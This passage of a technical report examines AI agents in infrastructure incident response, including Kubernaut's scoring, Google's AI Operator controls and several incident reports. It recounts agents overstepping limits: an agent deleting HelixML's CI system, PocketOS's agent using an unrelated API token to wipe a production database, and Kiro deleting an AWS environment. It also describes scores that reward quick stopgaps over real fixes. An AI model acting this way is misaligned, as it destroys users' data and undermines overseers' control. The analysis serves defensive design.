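The model instead chose a workflow that generated a new certificate authority and stored its key in a Secret with the missing name. This took about ten seconds, and cert-manager started issuing certificates again, but the bad commit stayed in Git. The model had noticed that the cluster used GitOps, but it justified the direct repair by calling the fault "an infrastructure-level certificate issue", although the incorrect setting had come from the repository.

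The model's confidence in its choice was 0.85. This was below Kubernaut's threshold for automatic approval, so the system sent the decision to a person for approval, and the repair went ahead. Kubernaut then gave the repair the maximum score because the alert had cleared and the service was healthy.

The developers deleted the new Secret to make the fault return. The model investigated again, this time with a history that counted the direct repair as a success. It chose the same workflow with the same confidence, and Kubernaut again requested approval.

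### Whether both repairs are valid

Kubernaut's developers consider both repairs valid. They say the system exists to restore service quickly, and that engineers are responsible for the permanent fix afterwards. This division of labour is reasonable in a serious outage. Many operations teams stop the harm first and look for the cause later. A direct repair would be especially valuable if the Git server were down.

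In this test, however, Git and Argo CD were working, and the direct repair saved less than three minutes. At the earlier illustrative costs, that is worth about $2,800, less than the $3,000 expected cost of a forgotten back-port alone. The ten-second figure also excludes the wait for approval. Certificates usually come up for renewal before they expire, so in practice there might have been days to make the repair.

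The two repairs also leave the system in different states. Programs that trust the original certificate authority won't automatically trust the new one, so they could reject the new certificates even though cert-manager reports them as ready. Kubernaut's comparison lists the certificate as restored in both cases and doesn't mention this difference.

According to the comparison, the direct repair may cause drift at Argo CD's next sync, but the greater danger is probably that Argo CD would report no drift. The setting in the cluster still matches the one in Git because both refer to the same Secret, and Argo CD doesn't count an undeclared Secret as drift. Engineers might learn about the bad commit only when they rebuild the cluster from Git and the certificates fail again.

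The direct repair is therefore a usable stopgap if the programs that rely on the certificates accept the new certificate authority and someone is responsible for reverting the commit. Kubernaut keeps an audit trail, but nothing in the test opened a pull request or assigned anyone to do the revert.

### What the score rewards

Kubernaut's score in this test covered only the first two rows of this table. The model never chose the Git revert, so the marks shown for that option are presumed.

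| | Git revert | New Secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert cleared** | 1 | 1 |
| **Service healthy** | 1 | 1 |
| **Time** | About 3 minutes | About 10 seconds |
| **Bad commit removed** | Yes | No |
| **Original certificate authority kept** | Yes | No |

When both repairs get the same score, a system that aims to restore service quickly has a reason to prefer the faster one. The history of past repairs can strengthen that preference. Kubernaut told the model to avoid workflows that had failed or worked poorly, but the direct repair counted as a complete success despite the bad commit. Over many incidents, direct repair could become the usual route without anyone deciding that it should.

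The test doesn't show that this had already happened. The model chose the direct repair in the first incident too, so the recorded success may not have affected its choice in the second. The developers could have checked by rerunning the second incident without the history.

They also interpret the 0.85 as a sign that the model understood the consequences of bypassing Git, but two identical scores are too little evidence for that. To find out whether 0.85 means anything, they would need to check how often the model was right across many repairs with that score. The person was involved because of the threshold, and at 0.80 the same model would have made both changes without asking.

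Kubernaut has a safeguard against repairs that treat only the symptom. If a workflow keeps succeeding but the same alert keeps returning, the system warns the model and recommends human review. In the test, the alert returned only because the developers deleted the Secret. If they had left it in place, the alert might not have returned for months, so the safeguard would have had nothing to detect.

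A later version of Kubernaut also bases the score on the service's metrics and on whether its configuration changes after the repair. The configuration check would help with the payments service, because the score for the direct patch should fall if self-heal reset the memory limit to 512 MiB. It would probably not help with the certificate, because cert-manager's settings stay the same after the new Secret appears. A patch that survives only because someone suspended reconciliation could still get a high score.

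A better score would treat a direct repair as provisional until somebody has back-ported it to Git. The certificate case shows that comparing Git with the cluster isn't enough, so the system would have to list everything the agent created or changed and keep the incident open until a person had dealt with each item. Kubernaut's users write the catalogue of workflows that the model selects from, so teams can also limit the choice in advance. A team could leave out the workflow that creates Secrets directly, or require approval for it however confident the model is.

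### Google's control plane

Google's AI Operator responds to production alerts, looks for the cause and selects a repair. Many repairs don't have an obvious place in a repository of configuration files. To *drain* a location, for example, the system stops sending user traffic there. It has to restore the traffic when the problem is over, but there is usually no new desired state to write into Git.

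Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, define five levels of autonomy according to who does each part of the work:

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Makes the change | Handles new, multi-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L0** | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| **L1** | System | Person | Person | Person |
| **L2** | System | Person | System | Person |
| **L3** | System | System | System | Person |
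| **L4** | System | System | System | System |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Google promotes an agent above L2 for one type of incident at a time, after the agent has performed well on past incidents that engineers have checked.

AI Operator never runs its own scripts against production. It sends each proposed action to an actuation gateway, a separate system that offers a fixed list of tools and turns the request into an exact plan. The gateway first does a dry run, which predicts the result without changing anything. It then confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. The check for other actions could catch the conflicting approvals that He and Yu's KedgeFlow misses. The open-incident check is weaker if the agent can open incidents itself.

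If the gateway finds a raised risk or something unusual in production, it downgrades an L3 request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. For example, draining a location might be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at peak hours, when the remaining locations have little spare capacity. This is roughly the opposite of break-glass access, since the agent is allowed to do less on its own in an emergency. It may therefore need an engineer's approval just when a large outage is keeping every engineer busy.

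Engineers also have a set of emergency controls, called the "Red Button", that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once. The controls work only on actions that go through the gateway, so they depend on Google's rule that agents have their own identities and hold no standing credentials like those of their developers. Pausing an action doesn't undo what it has already done and could leave a change half finished.

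A lasting fix to a configuration file still goes through code review at Google. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) shows this with a simulated outage. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, recommended restarting a program, and the engineer approved it. After the restart failed, the agent traced the fault to a recent configuration change and drafted a revert with an added safeguard. The engineer had to review and submit the revert before an automated rollout applied it.

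This division would suit many GitOps teams. An agent could restart the payments service directly, because a restart leaves the desired state unchanged, but it would have to propose a new memory limit in Git. As the restart in the simulation shows, however, a quick direct action doesn't help when the configuration itself is wrong.

After AI Operator acts, it waits for a set period and finishes if the alert has cleared. This check alone would have the same weakness as Kubernaut's score, but Google also tests the agent against a record of what engineers did in past incidents. A repair counts as correct only if it matches the record exactly, including which program version to restore. If engineers had reverted a commit and the agent instead created a missing Secret, the agent would fail the test even though the alert had cleared. The weakness of this test is that engineers also use stopgaps,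 which an agent that copied them perfectly would repeat.

Google reports that two kinds of tools reduced the time needed to mitigate an incident, but engineers still decided what to do, so neither result measures autonomous action. In a controlled comparison, a tool that suggests a likely cause to the engineer reduced the time by 10%. Dashboards that gather the relevant evidence reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they support.

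Papapanagiotou and colleagues say only that AI Operator has run successfully across thousands of incidents. They show one case in which it found the right cause and one in which it didn't. They don't report how often its L3 changes worked or caused harm, how often the gateway downgraded a request, or whether anyone has had to press the Red Button.

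## What incident reports show about direct changes and emergency access

Incident reports describe failures, which most of the builders' accounts do not, and they often give enough detail to work out which check was missing. However, they can't show how often such failures happen.

In three cases from 2025 and 2026, an AI agent deleted something in production. By contrast, during two outages at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, engineers couldn't get emergency access quickly enough. Cloudflare doesn't mention an AI agent in the response to either outage.

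### The Helix deletion

HelixML sells software for running AI agents. According to its report *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026), a HelixML engineer sitting in a plane on the runway at Heathrow gave Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, kubectl access to the production cluster. By the time the plane reached 10,000 feet and the internet connection came on, the agent had deleted Drone CI, the system that builds and tests the company's code. The engineer spent half the flight rebuilding it. Web pages wouldn't load, so colleagues sent the secrets needed for this, such as passwords and keys, over WhatsApp.

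HelixML doesn't say what task the agent had or which command it ran, so it is hard to assess the engineer's view that the agent "was trying to help." It is clearer why nothing stopped the deletion. The agent's login allowed it to delete things, nobody had to approve the deletion, and the only person supervising the agent was offline.

A Kubernetes role can let an account patch objects without letting it delete them. Such a role would have stopped an ordinary delete command, although the agent could still have broken Drone with a bad patch. HelixML therefore overstates the problem when it blames kubectl itself and argues that a credential that can resize a volume can also delete a whole namespace.

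The engineer also complains that there was no commit to revert. HelixML doesn't say whether its repository described Drone at the time. If it did, Flux could have recreated at least some of the deleted objects, but not any secrets that the team kept elsewhere. A team that plans to recover from Git needs to know where its secrets are and how to reach them on a bad connection. It should also replace any secrets sent through a chat app.

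After the deletion, HelixML removed the agent's cluster access. The agent can now read the repository, create a branch and open a pull request, but it can't push to the main branch or run commands on the cluster. A person merges the change and Flux applies it.

The first test came from a 4 am alert that Drone's storage volume was 91.5% full and would run out of space within four days. The agent found the volume's size in a Flux file, checked the storage software's documentation to confirm that the volume could grow while in use, and opened a pull request to increase it from 8 GiB to 20 GiB. After the engineer merged it, the volume was 37% full, and nothing had to be restarted.

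The agent had also warned that the deployment tool might not resize an existing volume, and it included a kubectl command as a fallback. Nobody needed the command, but if they had, someone with cluster access would have had to make the change directly. So even if agents can only make changes through pull requests, people still need an exception.

With four days to spare, waiting a few hours for a reviewer did no harm. HelixML concedes that there would probably be no time for review if a volume were going to fill in 20 minutes. It proposes merging volume resizes automatically once the agent has handled 50 of them correctly. This is a modest standard, because an agent that gets 6% of resizes wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting 50 right in a row. An automatic rule would also need a maximum size, because Kubernetes doesn't allow a volume claim to shrink, so reverting the commit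 wouldn't undo an oversized one.

A Git-only route would probably have prevented the original deletion, because the agent would have had to propose removing Drone in a pull request. HelixML's only evidence that the new arrangement works is one easy alert, reported in an article that promotes the product. The arrangement also depends on the agent having no other way into the cluster.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

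The PocketOS case shows what can happen when an agent finds another way in, here through a credential that nobody had meant to give it. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment, not responding to an incident, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that PocketOS used GitOps.

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies and ran its database on Railway, a cloud hosting provider. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates an AI agent's deletion of a PocketOS storage volume to 24 April 2026. The company was using the Cursor coding tool with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, according to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting the volume. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token was created for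 adding and removing custom web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

The agent sent one request to Railway's API, which deleted the production database without asking for confirmation. Crane said this took nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. The request also deleted the backups that Railway stored with the volume.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes but still had no answer about recovery more than 30 hours later. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the deleted data.

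When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane treats this as a confession, though such explanations are unreliable. The rule the agent quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them, so its wording didn't cover deleting a volume through a hosting provider's API, although doing so plainly goes against its purpose. Even with a better-worded rule, the agent could still have used the token to delete the volume.

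Restricting the agent to pull requests would not have prevented this deletion if the agent could still read the token. The same could happen to a GitOps team that allows its agent only to open pull requests but runs it in a shell with cluster login files loaded, like the shells of Comptech Lab's operators. If the token had expired after use, PocketOS's agent would have found no working credential in the file.

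### Railway's account and the change to deletion

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid, so the API handled the agent's request like one from a deployment script. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or project, which a customer can restrict to one environment. He acknowledges that the token creation process didn't make this choice clear and led users towards more access than they needed. A token restricted to the test environment should have protected production. But the narrower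 tokens, as he describes them, limit where the holder can act but not what they can do there, so a token for managing production domains could presumably still have deleted a production volume.

Railway already knew that its dashboard and API handled deletion differently. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

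Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced that the API now also delays volume deletions by 48 hours. Railway delays deleting the backups too. The delay protects against a wrong diagnosis better than a confirmation prompt would, because an agent can answer a prompt. It doesn't slow down an emergency repair, because the volume still appears deleted to the user.

The 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before the window closes. PocketOS's deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but a team might not miss a rarely used volume until Monday. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that empties a database's tables but leaves the volume in place. Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is reasonable for this API call, but not for data loss caused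 by agents in general.

Another complaint on Railway's forum is closer to incident response. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo says that Railway's built-in agent was asked only to analyse a connection error but deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. The claim is unverified, and nobody replied in the thread. Abdelwahab says that Railway's agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review, but the customer doesn't say whether a review took place. If it did, the customer may have approved the deletion without understanding it.

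### Kiro and the AWS interruption

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause of a 13-hour AWS interruption in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to change a system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention.

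Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It called the interruption brief but gave no duration. It has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

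In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but neither account gives enough detail to tell whether an engineer would have deleted a working environment to fix an issue.

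Reports also conflict about a second incident. The Financial Times wrote that AI tools had caused at least two AWS outages. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

If the agent could only have proposed the deletion in Git, a reviewer could have refused it, but might not have recognised it as a deletion. In CloudFormation and similar tools, changing one property of a resource can make the tool create a replacement and delete the original, so a one-line pull request can have the same effect as a delete command. Reviewers need to see a preview of what the tool will do as well as the changed line.

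Having a person make the change doesn't always prevent an outage either. Fortune (2026) covered a later series of outages at Amazon's retail site. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice from an agent. The agent had based the advice on an outdated internal wiki.

### When Cloudflare's staff could not get in

Cloudflare uses its own security products to control access to its internal systems. On 18 November 2025, a fault in its network also stopped its login product, Cloudflare Access, from working for most users (Cloudflare, 2025).

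The fault began when a routine change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which roughly doubled the size of a file used to detect automated traffic. The software that routes customer traffic crashed when the file exceeded its limit of 200 entries. Errors started at 11:28 UTC. People already logged in through Access kept their sessions, but most new logins failed until 13:05, when engineers switched Access and a storage service to an older version of the routing software. Core traffic was mostly back to normal by 14:30.

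Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing similar outages, acknowledges that security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both this outage and another in December. Some internal tools were also unavailable because they depended on the systems that had failed. Many customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings unless they already had an active session or an API token. Customers with a long-lived token, the kind that did so much damage at PocketOS, could keep working.

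Cloudflare doesn't say how many minutes the access problems added, and they weren't the only cause of delay. At first the system kept recovering and failing again because it generated a new file every five minutes and only some were bad. Cloudflare's status page also happened to go down at the same time, and the team suspected an attack. The team did not focus on restoring the file until 13:37, and it took another 47 minutes to stop the system from producing new files.

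The final repair was a direct change. Engineers stopped the automatic production of the file, put an earlier version into the distribution queue by hand, and restarted the routing software. If they had left the process that generated the bad files running, it could have overwritten their repair within five minutes. The GitOps equivalent would be to suspend reconciliation and then patch the cluster.

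An operations agent would have been locked out along with the engineers if it had to get a temporary credential through the failed login system. The Git route might also have been unavailable if the Git server used the same login. A team can check its own setup for these problems by switching off the login system in a test environment and trying both an emergency merge and a direct change.

### A fast change that caused an outage

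Cloudflare's outage on 5 December shows that fast access can also cause an emergency. Engineers were responding to a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used programming framework. To protect customers, they began using Cloudflare's gradual deployment system to release a first change, which increased the amount of data the firewall could inspect in each request.

A change at Cloudflare caused errors in an internal testing tool. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*, engineers disabled the tool with a global switch. Cyber Daily reports that this second change went to the whole network without a gradual rollout and triggered a bug in older routing software. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for 25 minutes, until engineers reverted the second change.

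The vulnerability gave the engineers reason to hurry, but the change that caused the outage only turned off a testing tool. A team's emergency rules should therefore apply to each change separately, because an urgent security fix doesn't make every related change urgent. For example, an agent permitted to patch the payments service during an outage should not also be able to switch off a failing test across the cluster.

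Cloudflare responded by slowing ordinary configuration changes and widening emergency access. It now releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if monitoring detects a problem. Cloudflare says in its May 2026 follow-up that only a handful of people could previously use its break-glass routes, which covered only some of the tools. It has since built backup authorization for 18 important services and written emergency scripts. More than 200 staff practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

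Cloudflare doesn't report how long people took to get access in the drill, or whether the new routes have shortened a real outage. Giving more people emergency access also creates more accounts that an attacker could take over. Cloudflare uses AI agents at a safer point, checking proposed code against its engineering rules and calling for extra human review if they find a violation.

### What the two groups show together

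The table compares how several safeguards would probably have affected each case. The entries are judgments based on the published facts.

| Safeguard | Helix | PocketOS | AWS Cost Explorer | Cloudflare, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent can only open pull requests** | Probably prevents the deletion | No effect while the agent can read the token | Prevents it if the reviewer recognises the deletion | No effect |
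| **Credential without delete rights** | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion | Probably prevents the deletion | No effect |
| **Delayed deletion** | Easier recovery | Much faster recovery | Unclear | No effect |
| **Second person approves access** | Might prevent it | No effect, because the token already existed | Might prevent it | Could delay the repair |
| **Login that works during an outage** | No effect | No effect | No effect | Faster access for engineers |

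No single safeguard helps in every case. The agents at Helix and PocketOS had broad access when there was no known emergency, while Cloudflare's engineers lacked access during an emergency. The same company can have both problems. For example, a team could have a production token in a forgotten file and still be unable to log in when its identity system fails.

The cases therefore support giving trained people an independent emergency login, testing it regularly, and preventing agents from using it. They offer little support for giving agents their own emergency credentials. An agent might have found Cloudflare's bad file sooner, but it could have done so with read-only access.

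This conclusion rests on a small and unusual set of incidents. HelixML published its mistake while promoting a product that addresses it. The PocketOS incident became widely known because the company's founder was angry with two suppliers and wrote about them publicly. Cloudflare's outages affected too many websites to go unnoticed. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never released its internal report on the December interruption, so the public learned about Kiro's role only from unnamed sources.

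Successful emergency repairs are even less likely to become public. Suppose that companies make 1,000 emergency direct changes and ten of them cause harm. If companies publish half of the harmful cases and 1% of the rest, readers will see five harmful changes and about ten successful ones. About a third of the published changes will have caused harm, compared with 1% of all changes. Published reports can also understate how often direct changes cause harm, because few companies would publish a report about a forgotten back-port that brought back a crash for ten minutes.

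These reports are more useful for estimating H, the cost of a harmful change in the earlier cost comparison, than Δp, the added chance of one. PocketOS's losses included a day of rebuilding bookings by hand and billing records that Crane expected to take weeks to correct. A team can use these details to estimate how much a similar deletion would harm its own customers, but not how likely its agent is to cause one.

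## Experiments on writing direct changes back into the repository

The earlier cost comparison includes q, the chance that a team forgets the back-port, and R, the cost of forgetting it, but leaves out the case where someone gets the back-port wrong. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can write back-port patches. An experiment can measure how often the patch is right, because the experimenter knows the correct answer in advance. It can't show whether a busy team would merge the patch or should have kept the emergency change at all.

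### Why copying the live state into Git doesn't work

The simplest back-port would be to download the payments deployment from the cluster and save it over the file in Git, but this would add much more than the engineer's change. Kubernetes fills in defaults for fields that nobody set and adds identifiers, timestamps, a status section and a record of which program owns which field. ConfigButler's *GitOps Reverser* (2026), an open-source tool that writes live Kubernetes changes to Git without using AI, strips out this runtime data before committing.

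Some live values are real settings but don't belong in Git, because another program keeps changing them. If an autoscaler has just raised the payments service to five copies, a commit would preserve a number chosen for a brief busy period. But if the team leaves the number out of Git, Kubernetes defaults to one copy, according to Flux, so a fresh installation starts with a single copy until the autoscaler reacts. With an ignore rule, the team can commit a sensible starting number. Flux applies it when creating the deployment, then leaves it to the autoscaler.

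Templates cause the most trouble when writing live changes back to Git. Many teams store templates and a file of values there instead of finished manifests, and Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes, generates the manifests from them. In an example from *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025), the values file contains `replicaCount: 2`, and a template inserts that number into the deployment's `spec.replicas` field. The live deployment contains only the 2, with no pointer to the line it came from. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) reports that Archer, a tool that checks live Kubernetes objects against a model of the intended architecture, can't trace what it finds back to the values, templates or patches behind it.

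### Scaling the payments service from 3 copies to 10

Suppose the payments service runs in development, staging and production, and all three use the same Helm chart. A shared values file sets `replicaCount: 3`. Each environment also has a small file of its own, whose values override the shared ones. One night a backlog of payments builds up, and the operations agent scales production from 3 copies to 10 with a direct change. In the morning, somebody has to make Git and the cluster match again. There are at least four ways to do it:

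| Follow-up | Production | Staging | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write 10 into the template** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Set the shared value to 10** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Set the value to 10 in production's own file** | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| **Leave Git alone and scale production back** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first two are wrong, even though both make Git match production and Argo CD would report the production application as synced. The company would run 30 copies instead of 16, and the extra ones in staging might use up a small test database's connections. Writing 10 into the template also removes the variable, so later changes to `replicaCount` would have no effect in any environment.

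If production still needs ten copies, the correct back-port is one line in production's own file. A reviewer could easily mistake an edit to the shared file for the correct patch, since both set `replicaCount` to 10 and only the file path differs. A preview of the finished manifests for all three environments would make the mistake obvious.

If the extra copies were needed only to clear the backlog, the team should return production to three copies, note why, and leave Git unchanged. A tool that writes a patch whenever it finds drift would instead make the seven unnecessary copies permanent. Whether to keep or revert the change depends on why the agent scaled the service and whether that reason still holds, and neither the repository nor the live deployment contains that information.

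GitOps Reverser handles part of this well for Kustomize, an alternative to Helm in which each environment has an *overlay* that modifies a shared *base*. It never edits the base for one environment. To record the ten copies, it adds an entry to production's overlay, compares the manifests generated before and after the edit, and commits only if the intended change is the only difference. It can't do the same for a Helm values file. It also can't yet write an overlay patch for other fields of an object in the base, such as the 1 GiB memory limit from the earlier example. It commits the live changes it watches, so it doesn't determine whether to keep or revert them either.

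Two bug reports suggest that even programs that don't use a model can have trouble editing Helm values files. Both concern Argo CD Image Updater, which records new image versions in Git. Red Hat's *Git write back to helm values is incorrect during the first pass* reports that the program corrupted existing data when the file had other fields but no image name or tag yet. Fang's *Image Updater* reports that the program wrote raw Helm parameters where the file needed structured values.

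In *GitOps without Variables*, Grant and Richardson (2025) propose storing finished configuration for each environment, with no templates or variables. The number of replicas in production would then appear in only one place, so a direct change to it would be easy to write back to the repository. But a change meant for every environment would have to be made in each environment's file. They argue for the design in a talk given for the company ConfigHub and don't measure its effects.

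### How NSync turns an audit log into a patch

The most direct experiment on back-porting concerns Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources such as servers and networks from files. Unlike Argo CD and Flux, Terraform does nothing between runs. An engineer runs `terraform plan` to preview the differences between the files and the cloud, then `terraform apply` to make the cloud match the files. A direct change can survive for weeks until the next run reverses it. Terraform can detect changes to the resources it manages, but it can't discover new resources created by hand.

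*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents NSync, a system that writes such changes into the Terraform files. The paper's interviews with a major cloud provider identified incident response, performance tuning and temporary logging as among the situations in which engineers bypass the files. NSync relies on the fact that every change, whether it starts in a web console, on the command line or in Terraform, ends as a call to the cloud provider's API. The provider records these calls in an audit log, such as AWS CloudTrail.

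NSync works through the log in five steps:

1. **Clean.** It discards calls that only read data, keeps only the final success when a program retried a call, and removes details such as timestamps.
2. **Label.** A language model marks each remaining call as a create, delete, update, attach or detach, and names the resource. The API's own names can mislead. `CreateTags` updates an existing resource, for example, while `RunInstances` creates a new server.
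3. **Reduce.** Fixed rules group the calls by resource and keep what lasts. If somebody attached a disk and then detached it, the two calls cancel out.
4. **Patch.** The agent edits the Terraform files and runs a read-only tool, `drift_report`, which lists the resources that still differ and where the code defines them. The agent edits again until no difference remains. Another tool, `self_critique`, lists all the edits so far and asks the model whether each one was necessary.
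5. **Remember.** After a successful run, the agent can save notes for the next one. One of its notes explains that Terraform disables an event rule with `is_enabled = false`, although the API uses a field called `state`.

Yang and colleagues call the labelling and reducing "intent identification". The output lists what changed but doesn't explain why.

The agent never tests a patch by applying it, since that could alter production. NSync's special tools are read-only for the same reason, but the agents in the experiment also had a general tool for running shell commands. A team copying the design should therefore give the agent read-only cloud credentials.

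### The test and its results

Yang and colleagues created 372 cases from five public Terraform projects, which range from 47 to 1,930 resources. They narrowed 763 operational runbooks published by AWS to 90 usable scenarios and added some of their own. For each case, a model wrote a modified version of the project. The researchers deployed it from a separate workspace, so the original files contained no trace of the change. NSync then received the original files and the audit log. Its patch passed if `terraform plan` showed no remaining changes other than importing resources, the step that puts an existing resource under Terraform's management.

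The NSync experiments compared three agents, all running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed. The baseline agent had the log, a file editor and a shell. The second had NSync's tools but no notes from earlier runs, and the third was the full system, with both.

| | Baseline | NSync without notes | Full NSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share solved within three tries** | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
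| **Share solved on a single try** | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| **Text processed per case (million tokens)** | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The single-try figures are closer to what a team would get after an outage, because three tries help only if someone can recognise the good patch. The researchers had the correct answer to compare with. The notes raised the single-try average from 0.76 to 0.80, but on one project they lowered it from 0.70 to 0.65.

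Yang and colleagues also removed parts of NSync and reran it on one project with 61 cases. Without `drift_report`, the share of cases solved within three tries fell from 0.98 to 0.60, close to the baseline's 0.57. Without intent identification, the share stayed at 0.98, but the agent processed about 30% more text. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from showing the model a short, correctly framed comparison between the code and the cloud.

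`terraform plan` treats the files as correct, so it describes every direct change as something to undo. This framing matters because the baseline's characteristic mistake, seen in some runs, was to conclude that applying the old files would fix the drift. After a real emergency, doing so would have removed the repair.

Full NSync's remaining failures mostly came from importing resources. In one, the agent had to identify a logging rule by its log group's name followed by the rule's name, but it reversed them and never found the correct format. This kind of error is fairly harmless because Terraform rejects the import and somebody notices.

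### Why 0.80 probably overstates the result for emergencies

In 127 of the 372 cases, the researchers made a change and then rolled it back, so no lasting drift remained. These cases usefully test whether an agent can ignore a misleading log, but an agent that never edited anything would presumably get them all right and score 0.34 overall. If full NSync also got all 127 right, then on a single try it solved only about 70% of the cases with lasting drift. Yang and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, so the real figure could be higher.

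NSync also treats every lasting change as one that belongs in the code. Yang and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether to keep or revert a change. In the payments example, NSync would try to record the ten copies in the code even if the backlog had cleared hours earlier.

The injected changes were tidier than real emergency repairs. The researchers made each change by deploying modified Terraform code, so every change had a clean equivalent in code. Many of the scenarios are routine tasks, such as adding tags or turning on monitoring. The researchers also excluded irreversible changes, such as enlarging a storage volume. HelixML's agent proposed that kind of change for the nearly full Drone volume. The test also doesn't reproduce the failed repairs that different people might leave behind in a real outage.

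The check covers one deployed project at a time. If an agent edited a module that another of the company's projects also used, the patch could pass `terraform plan` and still change the other project at its next run. This is the same mistake as with the shared values file, and a high score doesn't rule it out.

The results don't apply directly to GitOps either. With self-heal on and reconciliation running, Argo CD would already have reversed the change, so NSync would find it in the log but not in the cluster. Teams would also need to adapt the labelling, though this is probably easier for Kubernetes because its API uses the same few verbs for every kind of object.

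### Letting ordinary code make the edit

Models also make mistakes when editing the file, even after someone has decided what to change and where. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, tested this step alone. (YAML is the text format of Kubernetes manifests.) Davineni gave every method the same correct instruction, such as setting `spec.replicas` to 5 for a named deployment, and checked whether the file ended up with that change and no others.

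In Davineni's own design, the model fills in a short form with the kind and name of the object, the field, the new value and the reason, but never writes file text. An ordinary program then downloads the repository, finds the object and uses a YAML parser to locate where the old value starts and ends. It replaces only that value and copies everything else unchanged, including comments. If it can't find the object or the field, it rejects the request. The program shows a preview before it opens a pull request, and it contains no code for merging one.

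Davineni compared this with three methods in which the model writes the text: rewriting the whole file, writing a *diff* (a list of lines to remove and add, with context to show where), and writing a diff and retrying if it doesn't apply. Two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, each did 83 tasks five times, for 415 runs per method.

| Method | Correct with Flash | Correct with Sonnet |
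|---|---|---|
| **Program replaces one value** | 100% | 100% |
| **Model rewrites the file** | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| **Model writes a diff** | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| **Model writes a diff, with retries** | 9.2% | 10.8% |

The low scores for diffs exaggerate the problem, and Davineni retracts the conclusion that model-written diffs don't apply. The strict test rejected diffs with wrong line numbers even when their content was right. When Davineni applied Sonnet's diffs with GNU `patch`, a standard tool that tolerates such errors, 96.4% applied. But 14% of all the diffs changed the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring setting, with no error message. The figure rose to 20.2% when `patch` also ignored differences in spacing. In a file with many similar services, the lines around one CPU setting can be identical to the lines around another. A stricter method that accepted a diff only if it matched exactly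 one place in the file applied 67.5% of the diffs, all correctly.

Sonnet's rewritten files were nearly always right. Its ten failures fell on six of the 83 tasks, and it completed each of those tasks correctly on other tries. A team might therefore test the method successfully and not see an error until weeks later. Sonnet also had to reproduce the whole file to change one number, which took about 9,300 tokens, compared with 50 to 150 for the form. An early version of the experiment limited Sonnet's output to 4,000 tokens, which made Sonnet appear to perform as badly as Flash until Davineni found the mistake.

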